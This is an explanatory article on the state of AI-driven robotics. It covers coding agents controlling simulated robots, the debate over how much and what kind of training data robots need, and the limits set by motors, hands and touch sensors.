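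By September 2026, models could write many of those building blocks with some guidance from a person. In a study led by the company Hexafuture, Ge and colleagues had Claude write tools for a simulated two-armed robot, such as one that picks up an object and sets it down elsewhere. Four models then attempted five RoboDojo tasks. They succeeded in 53 of 100 trials with the tools and in 18 of 100 when they had to specify each movement. Much of the gain came from swapping blocks, because the tools did most of that task. On the other four tasks, the models succeeded in 34 of 80 trials with the tools and 18 of 80 without them. The tools did not help with folding clothes, which the models managed in three of 20 trials with them and four of 20 without.

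Two of the models succeeded in 12 of 50 trials when they wrote the whole program in advance, compared with 28 of 50 when they checked the result of each tool before choosing the next. A plan that seems sound at the start can fail if a block lands slightly out of place.

A person using the same tools succeeded in 23 of 25 trials, so the tools were good enough for most of the work. The models' main weakness was deciding where and when to use them. When folding a shirt, for example, they often chose to pinch the tip of a sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing. On a physical robot, Astra used such tools to serve hot dogs in ten of ten trials and fold clothes in eight of ten. These are the company's own results, and its researchers did not measure the time they spent guiding the programming.

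The broadest independent test is a set of 1,156 simulated tasks with 47 kinds of robot. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight coding agents 456 of the harder tasks and let them move the robot directly, write programs or train a controller. When the agents had only the robot's sensors and usually no chance to start again, Astra solved the most tasks, 34%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25%, and five of the other agents solved 10% or less.

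The researchers also gave Astra the exact position and condition of every object and let it reset the simulation, including to a saved point partway through a task. A real robot has neither advantage. The table shows Astra's success on the 391 tasks where they could make the comparison.

| What Astra could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors | 28% |
| Sensors and exact information about objects | 45% |
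| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
| Sensors, exact information and resets | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Resets helped more than perfect information. At steps that needed precision, such as fitting parts together, exact information about the objects barely helped on its own. Resets let the agent fail at a hard step, restore the earlier state and try again, as programmers routinely do. Physical robots can't always do this, because a person can put a dropped block back on the table but can't restore a broken egg. The result supports the sceptics' view that AI succeeds at software partly because it can retry easily, though it shows how much an agent can achieve in simulation, where retrying is also easy.

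Acting in real time is also harder for these models. On 54 tasks with moving objects or opponents, Astra solved 23 when the simulation paused for it to think and 17 when it did not. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from ten to four. Without the pauses, agents nearly always wrote programs, because a program can react while the language model is still thinking.

For fast, continuous movement, even a program written by hand may not be enough. In a football match between humanoid robots, agents could write the walking motion themselves or train a network to produce it. They won none of 20 matches on a version of the task without a graphics processor. On a version that supplied one, along with reinforcement learning software and an example of how to use it, they won four of 20, each time with a trained network. The result shows that a coding agent can sometimes build a skilled controller that it could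 not replace with its own commands, though it doesn't prove that training was decisive, because the versions differed in several ways.

All of these agents worked in simulation, where their mistakes could not cause physical damage. Wang and colleagues have tried their interface on a physical arm only in a first demonstration, a game of guiding a loop along a wire. *VICTR* (2026) let Astra control a two-armed robot through software that the model had written. The paper likewise found Astra a capable planner but judged that models trained for robots were still better at physical execution.

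### Will robots follow the path of language models?

Some researchers expect these weaknesses to disappear as robotics adopts the methods that worked for text. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder divides the history of language models into three stages. Developers first trained them to imitate huge amounts of web text, then chose the examples more carefully, and finally added reinforcement learning, which made the models more reliable. He places robotics between the first two stages, with good methods but too little data.

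Vedder argues that imitation alone will not make robots reliable, because people can't keep correcting a robot by hand on every new task. He proposes copying real scenes into a simulator, letting the robot practise there with reinforcement learning, and returning the improved model to the physical machine. Tests of coding agents give this some support, since Astra solved 77% of hard tasks with full access to a simulator, and developers could use its successful attempts as training examples. They would still have to overcome the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a controller trained in simulation runs on a physical robot.

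Sceptics expect a long delay between laboratory success and practical use. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins call the recent progress "a real breakthrough", but compare robot manipulation today to self-driving cars in 2015, when many companies expected success within a few years. According to Understanding AI, which quotes all three, the remaining problems will take many years and perhaps decades to solve.

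Companies' experience with robots gives some support to this caution. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, a Galbot robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and staff had to train it on every new product. Galbot says the training takes five minutes and newer robots are twice as fast. Most robots also can't yet manage physical jobs lasting hours, partly because they remember little of what they have already done.

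Vedder and the sceptics could both be right, since a method may succeed in research years before robots that use it are cheap and dependable. They disagree more clearly about how soon robots will handle new tasks without lengthy preparation. A useful test of this is Holson's second list of challenges, published in January 2026, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

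## Where could training data for robots come from?

Many roboticists share Vedder's complaint that robotics has good methods but too little data. They disagree about how much data a general-purpose robot would need and how to get it. Language model developers could start with text people had already written for other purposes. By contrast, hardly anyone was recording how robots should move, so robotics companies have to produce most of their data themselves.

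### What one example contains

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so every page supplies both an input and the correct output. In a training example for a robot, the input is the camera images and joint positions at one moment, and the output is the next movement. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that developers usually get both by recording someone performing the task.

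*FineART* (2026), a dataset recorded on a two-armed robot, shows how much work goes into robot training data. Four cameras, one above the table, one low down and one on each wrist, each take 30 pictures a second. The system also records data from the joints 300 times a second. One team steers the arms, a second describes the recordings, and a third checks a sample of the descriptions.

A web video of someone frying an egg shows the cook's movements but doesn't record the angle of each finger joint or how hard the cook gripped the pan. Even if it did, a robot's hand may have a different shape. A model can learn from the web what an egg looks like and that it goes in the pan after the oil, but not which commands to send to the robot's motors.

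### The 100,000-year estimate

The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot training data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Goldberg calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, matching the text and image data would take about 100,000 years.

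The first figure is plausible. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would get through about 13 trillion words in that time, and Potter says the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, each about three-quarters of a word.

The time needed to collect 100,000 years of data, or about 876 million hours, depends on how many people record it. If each person recorded 2,000 hours a year, 10,000 people would need about 44 years and 100,000 people about 4.4. These figures assume that every working hour produces an hour of data. Goldberg made the same assumption in an interview with UC Berkeley News, which appeared in The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). He said that eight hours of work gives eight hours of data. For short tasks, the yield may be only a third of that, because operators make mistakes and have to put everything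 back after each attempt, according to *MolmoB0T* (2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI. At that rate, 10,000 people would need about 131 years and 100,000 people about 13.

Goldberg's target is also debatable, because it is the amount of data needed to match the language models of 2025, which may be far more than a useful robot needs. GPT-3, which could already write fluent text in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, or about 1,700 years of reading. Ten thousand people could record that many hours in nine months if every hour they worked produced an hour of usable data.

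It may also be far less, because an hour of reading and an hour of movement contain very different content. An hour of reading covers about 15,000 words. An hour of *FineART* contains 432,000 pictures, but each is nearly identical to the one before, and the hour may show only one person folding towels. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than language models because physical skill is more complex. However, a robot model that starts from a vision-language model can already recognise towels and interpret instructions, so it has less to learn from robot data.

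### Steering robots by hand

Teleoperation records the robot's own movements, so the data match what the robot can do. But every operator needs a robot, and the one used for AgiBot-World, a large open dataset, costs $30,000, according to *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026). At large scale, wages are probably the bigger expense. Assuming operators earn $20 an hour and each hour of data takes three hours of paid work, 876 million hours of data would cost about $53 billion in wages.

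Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they work slowly and clumsily. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of their recordings is useful for training.

In June 2026 Allshire and colleagues released ABC-130K, which Understanding AI still described in September as the largest open collection of robot demonstrations. It contains 3,553 hours, or about five months of continuous recording, of a two-armed robot doing 195 tasks, such as folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets. Allshire's team also trained models on a private collection of 7,000 hours. The best of these models completed about 74% of a test of throwing bottles into a bin but only 2% of a test of turning mugs the right way up, so several thousand hours of demonstrations don't guarantee even simple skills.

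Pooling data from different robots can help. Open X-Embodiment combined about 2,000 hours of data from 21 institutions in 2023. Karl Pertsch, one of its organisers, recalls in Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that a robot learned to pick up a Coke can even though only the other robots' data had included one. Allshire and colleagues complain that the pooled recordings vary widely in quality and have unreliable labels. *MM-ABC* (2026) combined 12 datasets from 17 types of robot and had 5,166 hours left after cleaning, so even this pooled dataset contains less than a year of continuous recording.

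### Recording people without a robot

A cheaper method is to record people doing tasks with a handheld gripper. Hugging Face released one, called Grabette, in July 2026. It follows an earlier Stanford design in which a camera on the gripper films the scene and software works out from the changing view how the gripper moved. Because the person uses a gripper instead of bare fingers, a robot with a similar gripper can copy the movement.

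Gloves can also record people's movements to train robots. The robot company Sunday uses a $400 glove and camera kit shaped like its robot's three-fingered hand, according to Sacra's *Sunday Trains Memo Without Teleoperation*. A company could buy 75 of these kits for the price of one $30,000 robot. Sunday claims to convert people's movements into robot movements with about 90% fidelity. It's unclear how it measures this, and the errors could matter a great deal if they occur when the robot's hand touches an object.

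Generalist, a robotics company, has used wearable devices on the largest scale. In April 2026 it announced that the first stage of training for its GEN-1 model used more than half a million hours of data from people doing everyday activities, and no robot data. After training on about an hour of robot data for each task, the model averaged a 99% success rate on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist's previous model averaged 64%, and models trained without the first stage averaged 19%.

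These are the company's own results on tasks it chose and describes as simple, and it says other tasks have not reached such rates. GEN-1 used better training methods as well as more data, so the rise from 64% to 99% doesn't show how much the extra data contributed. The jump from 19% is more informative because it suggests that movements recorded from people can help a robot a great deal.

### Learning from video

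Ordinary video is even cheaper, and YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it by Goldberg's count. Even if every minute showed hands at work, that would fill only about a third of the data gap he describes, and he doubts that software can recover precise finger movements from 2D video. Researchers are trying anyway. CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes a system that can use any video focused on a person handling an object.

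Companies also pay for video filmed from the worker's point of view. In May the startup Shift offered to clean any apartment in New York City for free. Its cleaners would wear cameras under the brims of their caps, and Shift planned to sell the footage to robotics companies. This filming is cheap and lets people work at their normal speed. But the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, warns that tracking hands on video is inaccurate and that objects often hide the hands. Fingers tend to disappear behind an object just as they grip it, which is when their position matters most.

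The most encouraging result comes from EgoScale, a project that tracks people's wrists and fingers in three dimensions. Yuke Zhu, who leads a robotics team at Nvidia, presented it at a conference in June, as reported by 陈 (2026), in *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？*. A model first learns to predict hand movements from videos of people, then trains on matched recordings of people and robots, and finally on a small amount of robot data for the task itself. Performance improved steadily as the team increased the video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and less than 1% of all the data came from real robots. Pertsch is more cautious and expects that models will still need a large amount of robot data to learn the fine details of movement.

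### Robots that collect data while they work

Robots already doing paid work can produce data at little extra cost. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels in warehouses. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and together recorded 22 years of data. Ambi used the data to improve them and to teach them to stack parcels, which Goldberg considers a very different skill.

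Larger fleets could close the gap quickly. Ten thousand robots running day and night would record 100,000 years of data in a decade. But customers won't buy general-purpose robots until they are useful, and the robots may not become useful without the data. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" when he spoke to Understanding AI.

Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and relying partly on conventional engineering, such as programs that calculate a safe path for an arm from the geometry of the scene. Robots built this way can earn money before anyone has enough data to train them entirely by example. The weakness is that the data covers only a narrow range of tasks, so even a million hours of handling parcels may not help a robot much with laundry. Factories already have thousands of robots at work, but most repeat the same weld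 or paint the same spot all day, and companies save little of the data.

The table compares the main collections of real-world data.

| Collection | Method | Hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID (open) | Teleoperation | 350 | *MolmoB0T* |
| FineART | Teleoperation | 1,718 | *FineART* |
| Open X-Embodiment (open) | Pooled from 21 institutions | about 2,000 | Davison |
| AgiBot-World (open) | Two-armed robots | 2,976 | *MolmoB0T* |
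| ABC-130K (open) | Teleoperation | 3,553 | Allshire and colleagues |
| Scale AI (private) | Teleoperation and self-operating robots | over 100,000 | Davison |
| Ambi Robotics (private) | Robots at work | about 193,000 | Goldberg |
| Generalist (private) | Wearable devices | over 500,000 | Generalist |

The private totals are company claims, and the hours are not equivalent, since sorting parcels is much less varied than housework. Still, Goldberg's figure of one year for the largest dataset soon became outdated. Generalist's half a million hours come to about 57 years. In November 2025 the company was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 876 million hours would take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

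### Why simulation works better for walking

Simulators can produce training data without physical robots or human operators. The company Figure taught its humanoid to walk by letting a virtual copy try millions of times, rewarding it for walking well, and then loading the resulting controller onto the physical robot. Figure says a few hours of computing produced years of practice. Skild trained a controller for four-legged robots for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the controller kept a robot moving even after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half. Understanding AI reports that nearly every humanoid maker now teaches walking in simulation.

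Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on small details of contact. Suppose a robot holds a glass between two fingers. To keep it from slipping, each finger must press with a force of at least

N = mg / 2μ

Here m is the mass of the glass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the fingers grip the surface. For a 300-gram glass with μ at 0.5, each finger needs to press with about 3 newtons. If the real glass is wet and μ is only 0.25, each finger needs about 6 newtons, so a robot that learned in simulation to press with 4 would drop it.

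Mismatches like this one cause the sim-to-real gap. Friction also varies across a surface and changes as objects shift and bend. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Walking tolerates larger errors, since a robot that slips a little can often correct itself with the next step.

Developers try to narrow the gap by varying the simulation at random, a technique called domain randomisation. A walking robot practises on thousands of kinds of simulated ground, so that real ground is likely to resemble some of them. A robot learning to hold the glass might learn to grip hard enough for the most slippery case. That works for a sturdy glass but would crush a paper cup, so the robot also has to learn to judge what it is holding.

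Another difficulty is that a robot acting at random may never succeed, and so never earn a reward. In a 2017 experiment, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. It failed to learn when it was rewarded only for finishing the task. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours, but it held the hammer awkwardly, in a way that probably wouldn't work in reality, partly because the simulator modelled friction imperfectly. After the researchers added 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and with better technique. Simulators have improved a lot since then, but developers still often start with human examples.

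### A robot trained only in simulation

The Allen Institute avoided the problem of random attempts by using programs to generate demonstrations. In *MolmoB0T*, a scripted planner used each simulated object's exact position to select a grasp and calculate the arm's path. The researchers randomised the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions. They discarded failed attempts but kept successful ones in which the planner dropped something and tried again, so that models could learn to recover from mistakes. This produced 1.7 million demonstrations, totalling 5,704 hours, in 94,200 simulated environments.

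The researchers estimate that computing costs $2 to $5 per hour of data. At that rate, the whole collection would cost between $11,000 and $29,000, less than the price of one of the robots used for AgiBot-World. The estimate leaves out the work of building the simulator and its objects.

The researchers then tested the models on a physical arm without giving them any real robot data. The arm had to move everyday objects in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. One task was to put a banana in a bowl. Their main model succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2%.

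The paper attributes its model's advantage to the data, but the model's design seems to have mattered too. When the researchers trained a model with Physical Intelligence's older π0 design on the same simulated data, it succeeded in 46.5% of trials, well above the original π0 but only a little above π0.5. So the experiment shows that simulated data can compete with real data on this kind of task, but not that it is twice as good.

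Results were weaker on doors. A model trained only to open them succeeded in about 78% of simulated trials, but a physical robot opened a door in two of nine. Hardware faults interfered with the physical trials, and nine is too few to give a reliable success rate. The researchers also left out tasks where they expected simulation to be least accurate, such as fitting a peg into a hole, handling cloth, rope or food, and pouring liquids. These include much of what people do with their hands at home and at work.

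Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the research, told Understanding AI that the team had bet that diverse training data would overcome the sim-to-real gap. The team's experiments only partly support this. More demonstrations made models better at picking up objects, both in simulation and on the physical robot. A wider range of object types helped in simulation but soon stopped helping in reality, and adding environments while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed had little effect. The researchers suggest that the model's earlier training on ordinary images had already prepared it for unfamiliar surroundings. Each physical test had only 30 trials. The tests also covered only picking up objects, and variety may matter more for other skills.

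Better coding AI could expand simulation more directly than any other source of robot data, because scenes, planners and rewards are all programs. But someone still has to measure how real cloth folds or how a real plug catches in its socket before a program can imitate it.

### How much does more data help?

Researchers use scaling laws to predict how a model's errors will fall as its training data grows. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* published one for robots in November 2025:

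L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the model's error in predicting the next movement on a given task, after further training on that task. D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the first stage of training, and D_c and α are constants that Generalist fits to its results for each task. Under this law, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion. The size of that proportion depends on α, and the next table shows it for three illustrative values.

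| α | Error left after ten times as much data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | about 1,000 times as much |
| 0.3 | 50% | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times as much |

Goldberg's 876 million hours are about 1,750 times Generalist's half a million. If the number of sequences grows in proportion to hours, closing that gap would roughly halve the error if α is 0.1 and cut it by almost 90% if α is 0.3. Developers can't assume that α will be the same as for language models. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* found the same type of law in models that imitate experts, but its constants depended heavily on the task, the model's design and how the model divides its input into pieces.

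A scaling law of this kind also has no threshold at which a robot becomes generally capable, so there is nothing special about 100,000 years of data. The law can't hold forever either, because it predicts that the error will eventually approach zero. Some error will always remain, since two people doing the same task never move in exactly the same way.

Allshire and colleagues found that models with smaller errors in their predicted movements tended to do better on physical robots, but that these errors could not reliably predict success rates. Generalist tested physical robots and found that more data in the first stage of training raised success rates. The best results needed more than 550 hours of practice data for the task itself, though the company's later model, GEN-1, needed only about one hour on the tasks it reported.

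Generalist found that the quality and diversity of training data mattered more than its volume, and that its smallest models stopped improving as the data grew while larger ones continued to improve. The company announced that robotics was "no longer limited by data", but it said in the same announcement that more data kept improving its models and that it was collecting data faster and faster. The claim makes more sense if it means that Generalist has found an affordable way to collect data.

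EgoScale's results also suggest that each further gain requires much more data. Zhu describes the improvement as almost exactly logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the video adds about the same amount of performance. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours multiplied the data by 20, so an equal further gain would take 400,000 hours. Generalist has already collected more than that with wearable devices, but the next equal gain would take eight million hours.

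### How soon could the gap close?

Goldberg accepts that robots trained mainly on data will eventually surpass those built by conventional engineering, but he expects this to take longer than the optimists do. He told UC Berkeley News, in an interview carried by The Robot Report in September 2025, that humanoids able to perform surgery or work as butlers would not arrive within two years, five years "or even 10 years". He still described a severe shortage of data in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

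Krishna and Pathak expect much of the training data to come from varied simulations. Pathak argues that a model trained to cope with enough simulated environments and robot bodies will treat the real world as one more variation. Most of the experts who spoke to Understanding AI were less optimistic. The argument is strongest where the simulator already covers the right range of physics, as it does for walking and for moving rigid objects. But if no simulated cloth behaves like real cloth, practising on many kinds of it may not help.

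Collecting data from deployed fleets requires robots good enough to sell, which companies can build using conventional engineering, simulation or recordings of people. Goldberg favours this approach, so his estimate is best read as an argument against waiting for teleoperation to supply all the data. The companies' positions also tend to match their products. Goldberg's company sells parcel-sorting machines, Pathak's trains heavily in simulation, and Generalist has built its business on wearable devices.

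Two tests would help settle this question. One is to train a robot entirely in simulation and see whether it can fold laundry or plug in cables in unfamiliar homes. If it succeeded, that would answer the main objection to simulated data. The other is for Generalist to let outsiders choose the tasks for its latest model, GEN-1.5, which the company says can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. If that held for the outsiders' tasks, a robot would need very little new data for each job, and customers could start using it much sooner.

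## Do motors, hands and touch sensors set a separate limit?

More data can improve a robot only as far as its body allows. A better coding model can rewrite the program that controls a hand, but it can't make a finger's motor stronger or give the fingertip a sense of touch. Roboticists disagree about whether today's parts already limit robots or could do much more under better control.

### What a joint has to do

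An actuator is the motor, gearing and sensors that move one joint. It needs a lot of torque (turning force) for its weight, because a walking robot carries all its own motors. A 75-kilogram person needs around 200 newton metres of torque at the knee to jump, while a Toyota Corolla's engine produces 170, according to *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah* (Wensing, Wang and colleagues, 2017). The actuator also has to give way when the foot hits the ground, survive the shock, control how hard it pushes, and last. Katz notes in *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots* (2018) that meeting several such demands is often easy, but meeting all of them together is hard.

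Electric motors spin fast but turn weakly, so engineers usually add gears. With a gear ratio of N, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and the joint receives N times the motor's torque, minus losses to friction. The gears also make the joint harder to move from outside. If something pushes the joint round at speed ω, the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) has to turn at Nω, so its energy of motion is

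½ J (Nω)² = ½ (N²J) ω²

Here J is the rotor's inertia, its resistance to changes in spin. At the joint, that inertia is effectively N² times as large. The table applies this to one small motor with two gearings and to two real robots, using figures from Wensing and colleagues.

| Motor | Rotor inertia (kg m²) | Gear ratio | Inertia felt at the joint (kg m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, high gearing | 0.00001 | 100:1 | 0.1 |
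| Example, low gearing | 0.00001 | 6:1 | 0.00036 |
| HUBO Plus, a humanoid | 0.00000333 | 160:1 | 0.0852 |
| MIT Cheetah, a four-legged robot | 0.000303 | 5.8:1 | 0.0102 |

The Cheetah's rotor has about 90 times the inertia of HUBO's, but at the joint it feels only about an eighth as large.

High inertia at the joint is dangerous when a leg hits something. The rotor is still spinning when the leg stops, and the gear teeth have to absorb its energy. Katz estimates the peak torque on the motor's gear as

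T = 2πf · N · J · ω

where ω is the speed of the joint at impact and f is the frequency at which the rotor would bounce against the springiness of the leg. With the same rotor and the same f, a 100:1 gearbox takes almost 17 times the load of a 6:1 gearbox. Even at 6:1, Katz used gears that could withstand about four times the torque his motor could produce.

### How low gearing helped robots walk

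Sangbae Kim's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the Cheetah robot with low gearing. Outside forces can easily turn its motors, so the legs yield on impact without added springs. Little of the motors' torque is lost in the gears, so the current through the motors gives a usable estimate of the force at the foot. In bounding tests, where a foot was on the ground for as little as 85 milliseconds, the measured vertical force differed from the intended force by 14% to 23% on average.

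Springs are the older way to protect a highly geared leg, but they slow its response. In a simple model of a leg, Wensing and colleagues found that a spring like the one in an existing robot cut the frequency at which the leg could control force from about 80 to 13.5 cycles a second. They also scored designs on how well they soften impacts compared with a robot whose joints are locked. The Cheetah's score was 90% of the score for an imagined version with springs, while HUBO's was only 52% of the score for its own version with springs.

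Low gearing also made it practical to use reinforcement learning for walking. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Kim says people had tried this before, but robots with conventional motors broke when they made mistakes. He credits learning with solving much of the problem of walking but says "the hardware was the enabler". Faster computer chips arrived in the same years, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. But Kim's account describes a physical limit that better learning alone would not have removed.

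Low gearing reduces torque. A motor geared at 6:1 delivers 6% of the torque it would at 100:1. To hold the same load, it would need almost 17 times the current and would produce about 280 times as much heat, because heat rises with the square of the current. Designers therefore use wide motors, which produce more torque for their weight. A Cheetah motor without gears would have had to be 76 centimetres across.

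Designers choose different compromises. According to *Magnecko* (2025), many legged robots use gear ratios of up to 10:1, while Magnecko, a climbing robot, uses 18:1. Heat is still a problem even with moderate gearing. Katz's actuator can produce 17 newton metres briefly but only 6.9 continuously. That suits running, where each leg pushes in short bursts, better than standing still with a heavy box.

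Arms can benefit from the same idea. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) describes robot arms with 10:1 gearing that estimate torque from motor current, which avoids the cost of torque sensors. The idea is harder to apply to fingers because they have no room for wide motors.

### Why hands are harder

A motor's torque is proportional to the square of its radius times its length, so halving every dimension cuts the torque to about an eighth. Recovering that torque takes eight times the gear ratio, which by itself would multiply the rotor's inertia at the joint by 64. The smaller rotor has only about a thirty-second of the inertia, so the inertia at the joint roughly doubles. The extra gearing also adds friction. A small, strong finger is therefore harder to push from outside, and the friction hides light forces that the finger should be able to detect.

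One solution is to put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables (tendons). This keeps the fingers light, but the cables can stretch and wear, and they have to pass through a moving wrist. The alternative is to build tiny motors and gearboxes into the hand, where they compete for space with sensors, wiring and electronics (Friedrich, 2026, *AI can't outrun a humanoid's hardware*). Friedrich works for Allegro MicroSystems, which makes chips for robot joints and has an interest in the problem, but the shortage of space is real. The most sophisticated hands can make about 24 independent movements.

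Durability is another weakness. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work. Most robot hands are still grippers with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3, likewise reports that cheaper five-fingered hands usually wear out too soon for industry.

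Robots may lag further behind humans in touch than in movement. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. The table shows Bezold and colleagues' comparison of four kinds of artificial sensor.

| Sensor | What it measures | Strengths | Weaknesses |
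|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitive | Electrical change as a soft layer compresses | Flexible, detects small forces | Wears, drifts with humidity and temperature |
| Piezoresistive | Change in resistance as the material deforms | Cheap and robust | Poor at small forces, readings drift |
| Gel | Shape of the contact pressed into a soft gel | Very fine detail, detects tiny slips | Bulky, exposed gel wears |
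| Magnetic | Movement of magnets in an elastic layer | Sensitive and robust | Complex to design, other magnetic fields interfere |

The gel sensor comes closest to a fingertip's sensitivity, but its soft surface wears because it rubs against everything the hand handles. Magnetic sensors last longer, but the electric motors in the hand can interfere with their readings.

### Brooks's argument about touch

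Brooks thinks today's humanoids won't learn human dexterity from video, however much companies give them. He starts from three successes of machine learning: recognising speech, labelling images and producing language. In each case, he points out, engineers first prepared the data in ways that suited human senses, although people often say the computer learned everything from raw data. Speech systems, for example, use methods that telephone engineers developed to keep the parts of a sound that a listener needs.

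Nobody has a standard way to record what a hand feels and replay it for someone else, as people have long done with sound and pictures. Brooks concludes that companies training robots on videos of hands are collecting the wrong data, because the videos leave out the forces and sensations that guide the fingers.

To show how much touch matters, he cites an experiment by Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. She still lit the match, using her sight and the feeling left in the rest of her hand, so the experiment shows that feeling in the fingertips makes the task much easier, but not that it is necessary.

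The comparison with language also weakens Brooks's case. He acknowledges that researchers had long expected a machine to need experience of the world to use language well, and that language models succeeded without it. Perhaps robots can likewise learn to infer forces from pictures, such as those of a sponge flattening or a towel pulling tight. A reader who raised the comparison on Brooks's site pointed out that robots would still face the shortage of data.

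### How far have cameras taken robots?

Brooks illustrated his argument with the first list of household challenges from Holson, his colleague at the robot company Robust.AI. Physical Intelligence has since demonstrated ten of them, using models that rely mainly on cameras. Its robots were slow and often failed, but Brooks told a reader that speed was irrelevant because he was claiming that current methods could not learn such tasks at all. The ten demonstrations therefore count against the strongest form of his claim, as do the steady gains that Nvidia's team reported from adding more video of people's hands.

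They don't show that cameras will be enough for everything. Understanding AI says robots are still far from human performance even on these fairly simple tasks. Holson's own account of the limits, quoted by Brooks, suggests why cameras suit some tasks. Folding a towel needs little force, a camera can show whether the gripper is holding it, and an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. Finding the right key in a bag is harder with cameras because the hand blocks the view and the fingers have to identify each object by feel.

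Controlling force is harder than controlling position because small errors in position can produce large forces. Engineers have long handled this by programming an arm to behave as if it had a spring and a shock absorber attached. When the arm is still, the force it applies is

F = k · e

where k is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and e is how far the arm's target lies beyond the surface it is touching. Suppose a robot is writing on a whiteboard and misjudges the board's position by two millimetres. With a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, it presses with 10 newtons and may crush the pen's tip. With a stiffness of 500, it presses with only one. But the programmer has to know in advance where the arm should be soft and where it should be stiff, which is difficult in an unfamiliar kitchen.

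Most current robot models learn positions, and any control of force is a side effect. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that her team was surprised by how far this approach could go. Moving slowly also helps, because a slow arm has more time to correct its errors before the forces grow. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, accepts that some useful tasks need no force control, but he doesn't think a useful, autonomous humanoid is possible with position control alone. Parada also thinks even an internet-sized collection of position data would probably need something more.

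### Can a person do it with the same robot?

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, disagrees. He calls today's hardware "exceptional" and says that people who blame it are making excuses. He points to teleoperation, arguing that if a person can do a task by steering a robot, the robot's motors and grippers are good enough for it and the missing part is control.

Robots pass this test whenever an operator records a successful demonstration for training. Allshire and colleagues' operators could use the robot arms to take credit cards out of wallets, but the team's best model almost never turned a mug the right way up. Turning a mug over is hardly more demanding for the arms than taking a card from a wallet, so the arms are unlikely to be the main obstacle. Some companies plan to sell or use robots controlled by people. According to Bezold and colleagues, the first version of 1X's Neo that people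 could buy was a teleoperated home assistant, and Apptronik has people steer its Apollo robot to collect data for later autonomous use.

Other tasks are usually too hard for operators. Holson notes that operators get no force feedback from the robot's wrists, have no sense of touch and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. By his rough estimate from videos, this limits them to tasks that tolerate errors of one to three centimetres. Rolling a screw between two fingers or starting it in a threaded hole would therefore be very difficult.

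A failure of this kind doesn't prove that the hand is inadequate, because the operator may have failed for lack of physical feedback. Controls that let the operator feel forces on the robot hand could help separate the two explanations. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT fixed a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel forces from its joints, while sensors on the robot hand record touch. If people could do a new task with such a glove but not with ordinary controls, the robot's motors would be good enough and the missing feedback would be the problem. If they still failed, the hand itself would be a more likely cause.

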